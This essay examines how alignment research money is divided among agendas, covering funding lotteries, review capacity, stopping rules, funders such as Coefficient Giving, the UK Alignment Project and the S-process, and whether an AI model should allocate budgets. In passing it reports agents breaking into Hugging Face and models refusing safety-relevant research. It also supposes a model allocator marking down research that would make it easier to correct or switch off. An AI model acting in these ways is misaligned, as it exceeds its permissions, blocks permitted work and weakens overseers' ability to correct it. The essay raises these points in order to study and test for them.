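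The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its small research grants in 2022. Its fellows first check whether each application is good enough, and a draw then picks from the roughly 60% that pass. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the most recent round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, and institutions that the Academy had rarely or never supported also won grants. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may have contributed.

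A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) report in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that the foundation received 5,792 eligible outlines of at most 1,500 characters in 2024 and drew 500 at random. The winners could then write full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 of the 461 submitted. Women made up 47% of the funded applicants in 2024, compared with 38% in 2022, when the foundation considered applications in the order they arrived.

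Luebber and colleagues estimated that the lottery cost applicants, reviewers and staff working time worth €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone had gone straight to a full proposal. The second figure comes from a simulation based on what applicants said they would have done. Applicants split almost evenly on which system they preferred, but only about a quarter expected the lottery to fund better projects. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected.

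These results concern who applies, who wins and what the process costs. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* lists widening the range of topics and methods among funders' reasons for using a draw, but neither the British Academy nor Luebber and colleagues report whether the range widened. They also can't say whether the funded work was better. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years had been too short to judge the research. There is therefore some evidence that lotteries save effort and reach neglected applicants, but almost none yet that they keep rival approaches alive.

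Unlike these funders, an AI laboratory would be drawing from proposals written by a model, which can produce thousands of acceptable ones in a day. The mix of proposals the model tends to write would therefore determine each agenda's odds. If nine out of ten proposals in the draw were for benchmark projects, about nine out of ten winners would be too. The laboratory could prevent this by drawing separately within each agenda. It would also need a different quality standard for each agenda, because a requirement for measurable results would exclude most theory before the draw.

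Lotteries should not choose between whole agendas. In the two-agenda example, a coin toss that gives all 100 units to either A or B produces an average chance of success of 0.43, which is worse than backing A. Tossing a coin separately for each unit gives about 0.73. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* warns that lotteries could harm large research groups by leaving gaps in their funding. An agenda with three researchers may be even more vulnerable. With a one in three chance of funding each year, it would have a 30% chance of receiving nothing for three years in a row, and by then its researchers would probably have left. A laboratory could avoid this by reserving a share for the agenda and using the lottery only to choose projects within it.

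### Why reviewing time may run out first

A laboratory with enough processors can start another thousand agents in minutes, but a specialist takes years to train. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, employees who spent a quarter of an eight-hour day checking agents' work would have about 39 minutes for each agent-workday. Automated tests can check much of the code agents write, but they can't establish whether a new definition of agency is useful.

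Automation could also reduce the future supply of reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that experts develop their judgement through first-hand experience with hard problems, and ask where future experts will come from once agents do most of the work. An agenda with fewer than ten specialists could die out if it loses one generation of trainees. Part of its reserved share might therefore be better used to support junior researchers who do some of the work by hand, even if agents could do it faster.

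The five rules take different amounts of expert time to apply. Equal shares take almost none once someone has listed the agendas. Estimates of marginal return require specialists from every agenda, and exploration bonuses require a grade for each project. A laboratory could easily choose a rule that looks more precise and use up the expert hours it was trying to allocate on applying the rule.

A laboratory could give each agenda a fixed number of review slots a month. Even if agents produced 400 benchmark results and only ten theory results, the benchmark work would not take reviewing time from the theory work. Specialists in one agenda usually cannot review another, so the slots would mainly affect how reviewers who can judge several agendas divide their time.

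When a pile of results is large, reviewers can use the German foundation's method and pick results at random before reading any. If one in ten results were faulty, a random sample of 30 would contain at least one faulty result 96% of the time, so a sample with no faults is good evidence that the fault rate is lower. But a random sample will probably miss a rare success. If 400 results include a single breakthrough, a sample of 30 has a 7.5% chance of containing it. Reviewers should therefore probably use some review slots for a random sample and the rest for results that the agents put forward. Comparing the two groups would also show how well the agents choose.

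### Stopping an agenda that has failed

Any rule that protects agendas can keep a dead one going. Suppose the laboratory in the example learns that B can never work. If B keeps its 40 units, the chance of success is 0.52. Cutting B to a reserve of ten units raises that chance to 0.57, and closing B raises it to 0.58. Most of the benefit comes from cutting B to the reserve, which is also easier to reverse than closing it. So it makes sense to cut an agenda to its minimum on moderate evidence and to require much stronger evidence before closing it. Closing dead agendas still matters, because ten that each kept 5% of the budget would take half of it.

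For agendas with scores, a laboratory can watch for a plateau. For the others, it has to decide in advance what failure would look like, before anyone has a result to defend. The conditions might look like this:

| Agenda | Reason to cut it to its minimum | Reason to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | By the review date, nobody outside the group has used its definitions | A proof that no useful system can satisfy its central definition, with no repair in sight |
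| Interpretability | Descriptions of circuits fail causal tests on two successive generations of models | Repeated evidence that the methods miss the activity behind dangerous behaviour, with no proposed remedy |
| Scalable oversight | Procedures that work in easy replicas fail in harder ones | Strong evidence that a capable system can reliably mislead its overseers whatever help they have |

The agenda's researchers should draft these conditions, since they know best what would count as failure by their standard. A critic should then confirm that the conditions could realistically occur. The laboratory must also state whether each condition applies to a method or to the whole agenda. For example, DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders were a reason to do less work on that method, but a poor reason to end interpretability research.

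The time between reviews should depend on how quickly a promising agenda would produce results. Suppose a laboratory thinks an agenda is equally likely to be promising or hopeless. Each year, a promising agenda has a 20% chance of reaching a visible milestone, and a hopeless one has a 5% chance of appearing to reach one. After three years without a milestone, the probability that the agenda is promising has fallen only from 50% to 37%. If a promising agenda instead had a 70% chance each year, the same three years would lower that probability to 3%. Annual reviews may suit benchmark research, but they would lead the laboratory to cut slow theoretical work on very little evidence.

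Before applying a stopping condition, the laboratory should check that the agenda received what it was promised. If OpenAI had judged its Superalignment team on output, it would have learned little about the team's approach, because the team lacked the compute to try its more ambitious ideas. The laboratory should also check that the agenda's reviewers have had time to read its results.

Automated researchers can give a laboratory better evidence for deciding whether to stop an agenda. The laboratory could give agents from outside the agenda a fixed compute budget to look for a counterexample to the agenda's central conjecture. Checking a counterexample is usually much easier than finding one, so this would take little specialist time. If the agents found none, that would be weak evidence in the agenda's favour, and weaker still if they were all copies of one model, since copies tend to overlook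 the same cases.

Researchers also need a reason to report failure. If the leader of an agenda would lose the whole budget by admitting that its central idea is wrong, they may delay admitting it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest paying institutions for negative results, but warn that this could encourage people to mass-produce meaningless experiments. A laboratory could instead promise the agenda's researchers a year of funding for other work once they publish convincing evidence against their own approach.

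When a laboratory closes an agenda, it should record why and what would justify reopening it. Tomašev and colleagues note that records of past failures help agents avoid dead ends, but can also stop them from revisiting ideas that would work under slightly different conditions. For example, a laboratory that had closed its work on deceptive alignment as untestable should have reopened it when experiments became possible.

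## Who should decide the allocation

All five rules leave some decisions to judgement, such as which agendas belong on the list or how large a reserve should be. The people who make those decisions also need control of the resources that research depends on, and nobody controls all of them. Laboratories own the strongest models, foundations and governments have money, and outside experts mostly offer advice. The model has no formal role in the decision, but its proposals and rankings already influence the people who do.

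| Candidate | What it knows | What it controls | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | How unreleased models behave and fail | Model access, compute, their researchers' time | Products, competitors, shareholders |
| Philanthropic funders | The plans and budgets of many outside groups | Money for those groups | Donors whose fortunes rise with AI companies |
| Public bodies | Expert reviews from many disciplines | Public money and the power to bring funders together | Governments that want AI investment; contributions from laboratories |
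| Panels of evaluators | A few fields each, often in depth | Only the money that funders entrust to them | Friends, employers and rivals among the applicants |
| The model | Most of the published literature | Nothing, until somebody delegates | Research that would change or restrain it; its developer's interests |

### Laboratories

A laboratory can study its newest model before outsiders have access, and it can move thousands of agents from one agenda to another in an afternoon. Even critics such as Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Timaeus, accept that people with close access to frontier models are best placed to tackle some problems.

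Its founders still decided against joining a laboratory. They believe that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that people who join to try something else get drawn into urgent work on current systems. They were recruiting and raising money when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress how they differed from the companies. But Arb Research's estimates also suggest that research is concentrated, with over 500 people working on iterative alignment and a handful on each theoretical agenda.

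Commercial pressure may also be growing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies who helped make it. A listed company can still pay for research that isn't meant to lead to a product, but its managers have to defend the expense to shareholders. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute even though OpenAI had no public shareholders at the time.

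The laboratories have to be involved, because only they can grant access to an unreleased model. But they could keep control of the machines and share the choice of agendas. A laboratory might promise a fixed number of agent-hours each quarter and let outsiders decide which agendas receive them. It could still refuse an experiment that looked dangerous, but it would have to give a reason that others could dispute.

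Companies that give resources away today tend to keep a say in how people use them. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits on its training service for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company lists research directions it finds promising and invites other ideas, but applicants will probably write proposals that fit the list.

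### Philanthropic funders

A foundation has no product to ship, so it can support an agenda for years before anyone knows whether it works. A clear recent example is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has distributed more than a billion dollars for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, its largest AI safety grant according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

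According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution gets $108 million outright and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the compute. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

The money pays for work that combines theory with automation. Resolution argues that theory makes it easier to automate research safely, because even a rough proof can rule out a bad direction that would otherwise take many experiments to reject. Its researchers plan to alternate between theory and experiment, so that a false result has to survive two different kinds of check. They list five areas of interest, including scalable oversight, learning theory, and game theory, in which they include agent foundations. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

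This grant is evidence against a simple version of the drift argument, because it is the funder's largest AI safety grant and went to work that benchmarks cannot score. But it fits a subtler version. Resolution tells funders, as part of its case, that theory now offers more sources of ground truth than raising a metric does, so the theory that can attract this kind of money may be the theory that a machine can partly check. Resolution's founders know about this danger and say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

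The conditions on the $52 million concern staff and compute, so Resolution does not need a quick result to unlock the money. This suits slow research, but it also means Coefficient Giving learns very little from the conditions about whether the research is working.

Foundations often have too few people who can judge technical work. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back its technical safety grants, though the team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. A very large grant avoids this shortage because the funder investigates one organisation instead of dozens, but it also lets that organisation decide much of the allocation. At Resolution, a handful of research directors will choose their own directions and staff, and all of them will report to Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist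 at UK AISI.

Resolution's founders admit that they may hire experienced researchers whom smaller groups need, and that a big organisation has an advantage in raising money. They plan to give outside researchers a small part of the grant. If an agenda has only five specialists and two leave for Resolution, the remaining group could collapse even if its budget has not changed. The agenda would still survive if Resolution let the two continue working on it.

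Funders also influence which agendas exist before anyone applies. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to take on critical problems that "no one owns". This can rescue a neglected agenda if it is on the funder's list of problems. *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation between Austin Chen and Oliver Habryka, who both run funding projects, includes the complaint that Coefficient Giving's staff no longer publish their ideas as they once did. If so, researchers whose agenda gets no funding cannot easily tell whether somebody judged it unpromising or nobody considered it.

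### Public bodies

A government can lead the funding of alignment research, as the UK does with the Alignment Project. The project began in 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and some come with compute and expert help.

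The project invited applications from well beyond the usual alignment groups, in fields such as learning theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Its advisory board includes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. A public body also answers to elected politicians, who can ask why it turned an agenda down, while private foundations and AI companies face no such questions about their grants. But many small grants may not help an agenda that needs a critical mass of researchers in one place, which Resolution is trying to build.

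Companies with a stake in the results help fund UK AISI's Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon's cloud business, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic among the backers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection and only allows more of the already vetted projects to receive grants. This is believable for the first round, because experts had reviewed the proposals before OpenAI's money paid for more of them. Influence on later rounds is harder to rule out, when applicants know who pays and officials hope the companies will contribute again.

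A second problem is continuity. In February 2026 the government promised a second round. UK AISI now says that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Several researchers from the institute's alignment team, which had run the project, also left to found Resolution. A theorist who needs five years could not plan around a programme like this. Ministers could reduce the problem by committing money for several rounds at once and giving the selection to a board that outlasts any one team.

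### Panels of evaluators and the S-process

Alignment researchers disagree about which agendas deserve support. *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) argues that jobs and funding are biased against ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, was probably bad for the field because its researchers could have done something better. He was glad that people had tried the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work. A single decision-maker has to take one side in disputes like this, while a panel can fund both, but only if it doesn't average its members' opinions.

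The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to advise the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, avoids averaging. "S" stands for simulation. It works roughly like this:

1. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the first dollar would be to each applicant, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. This gives a curve for every applicant.
2. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which express how much money the funder would like each of them to direct.
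3. Software simulates the spending. The funder's next dollar goes to the evaluator whose curve is highest at that point, and the evaluator's goes to the applicant with the highest remaining value.
4. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the software recalculates the grants.
5. The funder makes final adjustments.

Suppose three evaluators each direct $1 million and rate projects from 0 to 10. Two of them give a theory project 0 and the third gives it 9. All three give a benchmark project 5. A committee that ranks projects by average score puts the benchmark project ahead, 5 to 3, and the theory project gets nothing if the money runs out first. In the S-process, the third evaluator's first dollars go to the theory project however the other two rate it.

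The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows the effect in a real funding round, which recommended $19 million in grants. Of the twelve evaluators, six were in a main track and three were in each of two smaller tracks, named Freedom and Fairness. The organisers added a "synthetic mean" evaluator that used the average of everyone's curves. The Freedom track recommended $213,000 for the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, and $103,000 for a small project called Eisenstat Research Directions, but neither the main track nor the synthetic mean recommended anything for them.

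Under the synthetic mean, 37 of the 80 listed recipients got nothing. This overstates what a committee would have cut, because that mean allocated only $1.7 million and the other evaluators had already covered some projects' needs. Also, many of the 80 work on policy or biosecurity rather than alignment. Even so, two theoretical groups got money they would not have got from the main track or the synthetic mean.

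Protecting minority opinions also protects bad ones. Evaluators in the 2024 round could publicly disown a grant but not block it, and one grant of $119,000 went onto the list even though two evaluators had disowned it. This is acceptable for most alignment research, since a useless project wastes only its budget. A project that could cause harm, for example by making dangerous capabilities easier to build, needs a separate safety check.

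Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026, extends this method to many funders. Each funder and evaluator writes a funding order, a list of whom to fund first and up to what amount. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose funder X is giving away $2 million and funder Y $1 million. X wants a project to receive up to $90,000 in total, and Y wants it to receive up to $150,000. X pays $60,000 of the first $90,000 and Y pays $30,000. Y pays the remaining $60,000 alone. If anyone changes their budget or funding order, the software recalculates what each funder pays.

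Funders can see the likely result before they commit anything, and no participant can veto another's grant. Habryka suggests that a funder spend about ten hours deciding which evaluators to trust, or 50 hours choosing projects directly. He expected participants to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. Lightcone Commons has since decided that round's grants.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, whichever agenda it goes to, but they earn more if they appeal to rich funders. Personal ties are harder to avoid. Habryka runs the platform and is also an evaluator, and his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, received money in the 2024 round. Other evaluators lead their own research groups or funds. In such a small field, barring evaluators from assessing their own employers' applications seems more realistic than finding experts with no ties.

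Panels also run out of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its latest round, in which each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications. That allows at most nine minutes per application, about what the *TASTE* raters had. The evaluator spent more than 30 hours, still felt short of time, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore fields they don't know. This should improve the reviews they write, but an agenda that no evaluator follows may get no review. The organisers could check for such gaps before each round and recruit somebody who knows the missing field.

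### Dependence on a few fortunes

These arrangements look more independent of one another than they are:

| Case | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, $52 million of it conditional | Coefficient Giving |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | The UK government and partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 round | $19 million recommended | Jaan Tallinn |
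| Lightcone Commons, first round | $15–25 million expected | At least eight funders, led by Tallinn and Moskovitz |

The Resolution grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, at about $1.35 to the pound. Tallinn's $10 million and Moskovitz's $5 million made up about three fifths of the total on the tentative list of funders for Lightcone's first round. Organisations with several funders often depend on the same people. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the safety group FAR.AI announced commitments of over $30 million. Its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

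One donor can supply the money while several people decide how to spend it. Tallinn pays for the S-process, but lets people with very different views direct his money. Ten donors who all follow one adviser, human or AI, would in effect be a single decision-maker. For a portfolio of agendas, the number of people who can independently approve funding matters more than the number of donors, at least until the largest donor stops giving.

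That could happen to several donors at once. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also holds AI investments and has promised part of the future proceeds to fight malaria (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). The next wave of donors will probably be even more exposed. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that new AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic has since listed. The $40 billion covers all causes, and Berger gave no figure for alignment research.

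Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), published during an online debate about funding strategy in November, begins with the chance of a crash, defined as a fall of around 80% in the value or revenue of the leading laboratories within two years. One respondent guessed that the risk was higher than 10%, the figure Claude had given them. If so, a donor with half their wealth in AI companies would face more than a 10% chance of losing about 40% of that wealth. After such a loss, funders who protected their largest grants would have to cut small agendas more deeply.

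Another reply suggested that this may not matter much, because safety funding is worth less if AI has stalled. On that view the link is even useful, since donors have the most to give when AI is advancing fastest. Whether this holds depends on why the companies lose value. Chen mentions that a government might shut down one company in favour of another, in which case dangerous development could continue while the money for studying it disappeared. A funder could guard against this by setting aside enough cash to support small agendas for several years, which would cost little compared with a grant of $160 million.

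The same investments create a conflict of interest even without a crash. Stan points out that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and that OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies. Donors with shares in those companies could lose money if an agenda showed that current methods can't make AI safe. There is no sign that this has stopped a grant, and the Resolution case suggests it hasn't. Its founders said publicly that they might find only obstacles, and that they want to be free to speak loudly about them. Publishing donors' holdings next to their grants would let others look for a link between the two.

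### Renting a laboratory's model

Outside groups widen the range of agendas only if they can pursue ones that a laboratory would not. Most of them will rent a laboratory's model to do this, which gives the laboratory two kinds of influence.

A laboratory controls access to its models, though it may not be free to decide alone who gets it. Resolution's founders expect some of the strongest models to remain unavailable to the public for long periods, and expect laboratories to refuse to share them with outsiders who lack good security. Good security is expensive, which is one reason Resolution chose to be large. A group of three theorists could not afford it, so they might have to use weaker models than the agendas they compete with. A funder could then wrongly conclude that their agenda is less promising.

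The other influence is the model's habits, which affect outside groups that use it too. Resolution plans to use Codex and Claude Code, the same agents that the companies sell to everyone. If Claude rarely proposes new definitions of agency at Anthropic, it probably won't propose many at Resolution either, unless somebody asks for them.

Three features of Resolution's plan reduce this problem. Its human research directors will set the agendas, so an agenda can start even if a model is unlikely to propose it. Results will have to pass both theoretical and experimental checks, whichever model produced them. Its staff also intend to have one developer's model check another's work, although the studies of correlated errors suggest that this will catch fewer mistakes than one might hope. None of these features covers the many small choices made during the research, such as which lemma to try or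 which failed experiment to abandon. In the August study, agents given human ideas drifted away from them through such choices.

An outside group can probably pursue a different agenda with a rented model, as long as people keep making the choices that define the agenda. The group could check whether they do by recording whether a person or a model first suggested each direction it took. If the model's share rose from a fifth to four fifths over two years, the agenda would have little real independence. The group could also give a sample of its open questions to an open-weight model, to see whether it suggested different directions from the rented one.

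Open-weight models also help with access, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a group has already downloaded. Running one takes hardware, which some funders provide. For example, the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and compute in San Francisco and Berlin, with the stated aim of countering the concentration of compute and decision-making in AI. These resources make a group less dependent on a laboratory's permission, but they don't ensure that the group thinks differently, since open models may have learned similar habits from similar training data.

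### Letting the model decide

The first argument for letting the model decide is that everyone else is short of time. An evaluator with nine minutes per application can't read the literature behind it. A model could spend an hour on each of 200 applications, at a total cost of about $800 at the August rate of $4 an hour, and apply the same standard to all of them. Experienced researchers are a weak alternative, given how often the *TASTE* raters disagreed. One reply to Austin Chen went further, claiming that AI systems are already superhuman at forecasting.

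Forecasting skill would help, but forecasters learn how good they are from questions that resolve, such as whether Anthropic's value will fall by 80% within two years. We may never learn whether another $10 million for agent foundations would make a superintelligence safer, because nobody will see what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. It is also odd to ask Claude to estimate the chance that its own developer's value collapses. Its estimate may be good, but few funders would accept one from an Anthropic employee without a second opinion.

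A model that allocates the research budget has conflicts of interest. Some agendas aim to make models easier to correct, retrain or switch off, and the refusals that Souly and colleagues recorded were concentrated on research into safety-relevant behaviour. A habit that training produced by accident would be enough to bias the budget, even if the model had no motive. If copies of the model also write the proposals and carry out the work, an allocator built on the same model would be judging its own output.

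The April and August experiments say little about any of this, impressive as they are. In both, a score told the agents which of many attempts had worked. Suppose an agent's ideas each have only a 2% chance of success. If it can test 150 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

An agent that can repeatedly test ideas against a score could look brilliant even if its judgement before each test was poor. Whoever divides a laboratory's budget gets one attempt a year and no score at the end. Success on a scored problem therefore shows that a model can search well, but not that it can make the right choice before the results exist, as allocation requires.

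Before giving a model real authority over agendas, a laboratory would need evidence of at least four things:

- The model picks better projects than experienced people do, on decisions whose outcomes were not in its training data. Specialists should judge the outcomes by standards that each agenda set in advance.
- Its choices hold steady when somebody reorders the proposals, rewrites them in another style or removes the authors' names.
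- It does not mark down research that would restrain it. A laboratory could test this with pairs of proposals that use the same method and differ only in whether they would make the model itself easier to control.
- It will keep funding a slow agenda that has produced nothing visible yet, and can state what evidence would change its mind.

Baig and colleagues' results fall well short of the first condition. The other three are fairly easy to test within months, but the first takes longer, partly because it requires many decisions. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time (the best model's score on *TASTE*) from a coin toss, a laboratory needs about 200 independent comparisons with known outcomes. It could collect those for individual projects in a year or two. Four agendas offer only six pairs to compare, so with one review a year the same test would take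 more than 30 years, even if every review gave clear and independent answers. The only evidence of good judgment is therefore likely to come from choices among projects, and applying it to agendas will remain a guess.

In the meantime, a funder could treat the model as one more evaluator. The S-process suits this because the funder decides how much money each evaluator directs. If the model directed at most 10% of the budget and put it all into benchmark research, the human evaluators would still direct the rest. They should submit their first curves before they see the model's. Otherwise they may adopt its opinions, which would give it influence over more than 10% of the budget.

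If the model's choices turned out well, the funder could raise the limit for choices within an agenda and keep it low for choices between agendas, where evidence will remain scarce. The model's developer should not decide alone whether to raise the limit, since it gains prestige and perhaps sales when people trust its model with a budget.
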